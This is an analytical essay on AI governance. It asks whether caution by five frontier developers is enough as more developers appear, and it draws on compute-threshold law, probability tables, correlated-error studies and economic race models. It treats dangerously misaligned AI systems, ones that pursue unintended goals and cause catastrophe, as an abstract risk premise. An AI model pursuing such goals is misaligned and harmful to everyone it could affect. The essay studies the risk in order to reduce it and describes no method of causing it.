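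Defenders of compute thresholds usually cite Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is only a first filter. A later check can release harmless models that the threshold catches, but dangerous models that it misses aren't covered unless the law has another way to bring them in.

The EU's Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticises "systemic risk" as a flexible but uncertain legal category. The power to designate lets the Commission cover efficient models, but developers below the threshold can't be sure how it will be applied.

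The state laws have no equivalent. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 FLOP, and no official can designate such a model as a frontier model. Compute alone excludes developers below the threshold, so the reply fails for them.

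## Does a larger number of developers make caution by the leaders insufficient?

If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, caution by the leaders is not enough, because followers now reach most levels within months of the leaders. If only the newest models are dangerous, the number of followers matters much less, since about five developers train at the frontier. Those five would still have to be careful together, because several economic models of AI races suggest that one careful company changes little by itself.

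### The probability argument

Suppose that one dangerously misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and can cause a catastrophe, is enough to harm everyone. Suppose also that each of N developers has the same probability p of deploying one, and that their failures are independent. Then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows p. The table uses 2% to show how the formula behaves.

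| Developers | Chance of at least one dangerous deployment | Same, if five leaders bring their own risk to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 39.7% |

Perfect caution by five leaders eliminates the risk if they are the only developers, but removes only about an eighth of it if there are 30 others. While the total risk is small, it roughly equals the number of developers times the risk from each, so halving every developer's risk reduces the total about as much as halving the number of developers.

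The formula treats deployment as a single event, but developers release new models all the time. If five developers each ran a 2% risk every year, the cumulative risk would reach 45.5% after six years, even if no new developers joined.

### Do developers fail independently?

Developers learn from the same papers, train on much of the same web text and hire from each other, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had made them.

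*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent excess agreement between models can change drastically with the baseline chosen for "independent" models. Wrong exam answers are also very different from misaligned goals.

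The next table keeps each developer's own risk at 2% and changes only how much of it the developers share.

| Assumption | 5 developers | 12 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 9.6% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| Half of the risk comes from a flaw that all systems share | 5.9% | 12.4% | 27.0% |
| 10% chance that alignment is hard (20% risk each), otherwise no risk | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
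| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the third row, the total cannot exceed 10% because there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard. But if it is hard, a dangerous deployment is 93% likely with 12 developers, and increasing the number to 30 makes little difference.

Shared flaws also carry a risk, because several systems could fail at once. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a race to deploy too early also becomes more likely as developers' technologies become more alike.

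Developers also differ in how much risk they add. If five leaders carry a 2% risk each and 25 followers with weaker models carry only 0.2% each, the total is 14%. If the followers are careless and carry 4% each, the total is 67%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence for the second case. Participants in its race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, though companies with lawyers and investors may behave differently.

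### What more teams do to a race

The formula keeps p constant as N grows, but competition could push p up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

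The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

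With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Safety therefore falls in proportion to the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at e = 0.5:

| Weight of capability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
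|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 12 | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 12 | 33% | 43% | 49% |

More teams almost always mean more risk. The paper's exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Risk then falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The exception doesn't hold for larger numbers of teams, since the formula gives a risk of 43% with twelve.

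In this model, the race ends when the first AI arrives, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model therefore applies only to developers that could plausibly come first. It leaves out the main worry in the probability argument, that a follower deploys a dangerous system a year later.

### Models that disagree

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets the opposite result, with two competitors as the worst case. In the model, every developer ends up with a product, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. Any product above a single unknown level of strength causes a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the least restrained developer. With N developers, the gain from loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.08 for twelve, because a small advantage seldom decides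 who wins when there are many competitors.

I don't find this result very reassuring. The most reckless player sets the level of restriction for everyone, and the result holds that player's attitude constant as N grows. In practice, each newcomer could be more reckless than the existing players. Using a single danger level also assumes that all failures are perfectly correlated.

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that more firms do raise the risk. In their model, firms racing to artificial general intelligence split their resources between speed and safety. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the overall balance towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to have negative value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

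Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns numbers to a similar model, in which the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an input taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the only result is how the risk changes with the number of developers.

If one of the three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three were bound to that pace, the risk would fall to 6%.

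Rivals might even speed up when one developer slows down. If all developers are moving at nearly the same speed, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize for winning is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. That threshold is 3 times with three developers, 15 with five and 120 with twelve, so the more rivals a cautious developer has, the less it can expect them to follow its example. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of its authors work, the paper finds that a credible commitment by one company should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

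In September 2026, all five frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the developers give up some of the added safety to race faster.

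In the two-firm model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of a future race can keep both firms cooperating on a slower pace now. A higher risk of disaster makes this cooperation easier to sustain. With a dozen firms, each would have to monitor eleven rivals instead of one.

### The most optimistic developer decides

This can happen even if no developer is reckless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that every actor wants only the common good. Each must decide whether to do something, here deploying a system, whose true value V nobody knows. Each estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, p is the chance that a given actor's error is large enough to make its estimate positive. One actor is enough to deploy the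 system, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, even though the average may be quite accurate.

With normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that somebody deploys a harmful system is:

| True value of deploying | 1 developer | 5 developers | 12 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 87% | 99% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 24% | 50% |

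The 2% in the probability argument thus corresponds to a system so harmful that a developer would have to misjudge the harm by about two standard deviations. When the harm is less obvious, p is much larger.

Actors who understand the problem can raise their bar and act only if their estimate of an action's value is well above zero. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Raising the bar works well if everyone does it. With twelve developers and a system whose true value is −1, a bar of 1 for all twelve cuts the chance of deployment from 87% to 24%. If only five leaders adopt that bar, the chance is still 73%.

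The paper also recommends pooling information, voting, or deferring to laws and institutions. Its best precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year. The example is hopeful, but those scientists knew one another and weren't competing for trillions of dollars.

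Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access. They reply that successful mavericks may just be easier to remember than harmful ones. For AI, the model probably understates the problem in one respect, because companies profit from deploying and their errors are likely to favor deployment.

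The same logic applies to agreements, which any one participant can spoil by refusing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving this reason for not pausing AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### What a lead is worth

A good argument for concentrating on the leaders is that the largest spenders develop new dangerous capabilities first. Heim and Pilz therefore conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They describe the interval before others catch up as a critical period, when leaders can warn governments and build defences.

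How much this helps depends on the danger. In computer security, a leader's model can find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them, and a leader can run many more copies. In biology, even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed. Some biological models also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues put DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold at only 10^20 FLOP, so a dangerous model of this kind could come from a developer not considered a leader.

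The critical period is also short. Open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models, and a leader may need part of that time to discover what its own model can do. A leader that paused for four months out of caution would use up its lead unless its followers slowed too.

### The danger of having few developers

If each developer adds risk, the obvious remedy is to have fewer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives this some support. Its co-author Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

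Limiting frontier AI to a few developers has its own danger. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many people who run the leading companies are thoughtful, but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system." This objection applies to any plan that relies on the leaders' caution, even if they are cautious.

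Gan's model includes two ways to slow a race without removing any developers. One is a research rule that binds every developer, although companies that agreed on such a rule among themselves might breach competition law. The other is for every developer to publish its findings about capabilities immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches people outside the race, which makes the spread of dangerous capabilities worse.

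### Which count each side needs

| Position | Count that matters | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer above a dangerous level adds risk | capability count at that level | 23 to 29 for GPT-4-class, December 2025; six above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, July 2026 |
| Racing for first place is the main danger | frontier-relative count | five, late 2026 |
| One optimist decides for everyone | capability count, plus anyone able to adapt an open-weight model | no reliable figure |
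| A few companies would hold too much power | frontier-relative count and share of compute | five, with probably under half of the world's AI compute |

GPT-4-class models are clearly not at the dangerous level, because the danger would have become apparent by now. Their spread shows how quickly a capability reaches more developers, but the number of developers at whatever level turns out to be dangerous could still be zero.

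The decision to release a model's parameters matters most for the unilateralist's curse because nobody can reverse it. Before a release, N is the number of developers with a model that good. Afterwards, N includes everyone with enough hardware to run or modify the model, even if few developers could have trained it.
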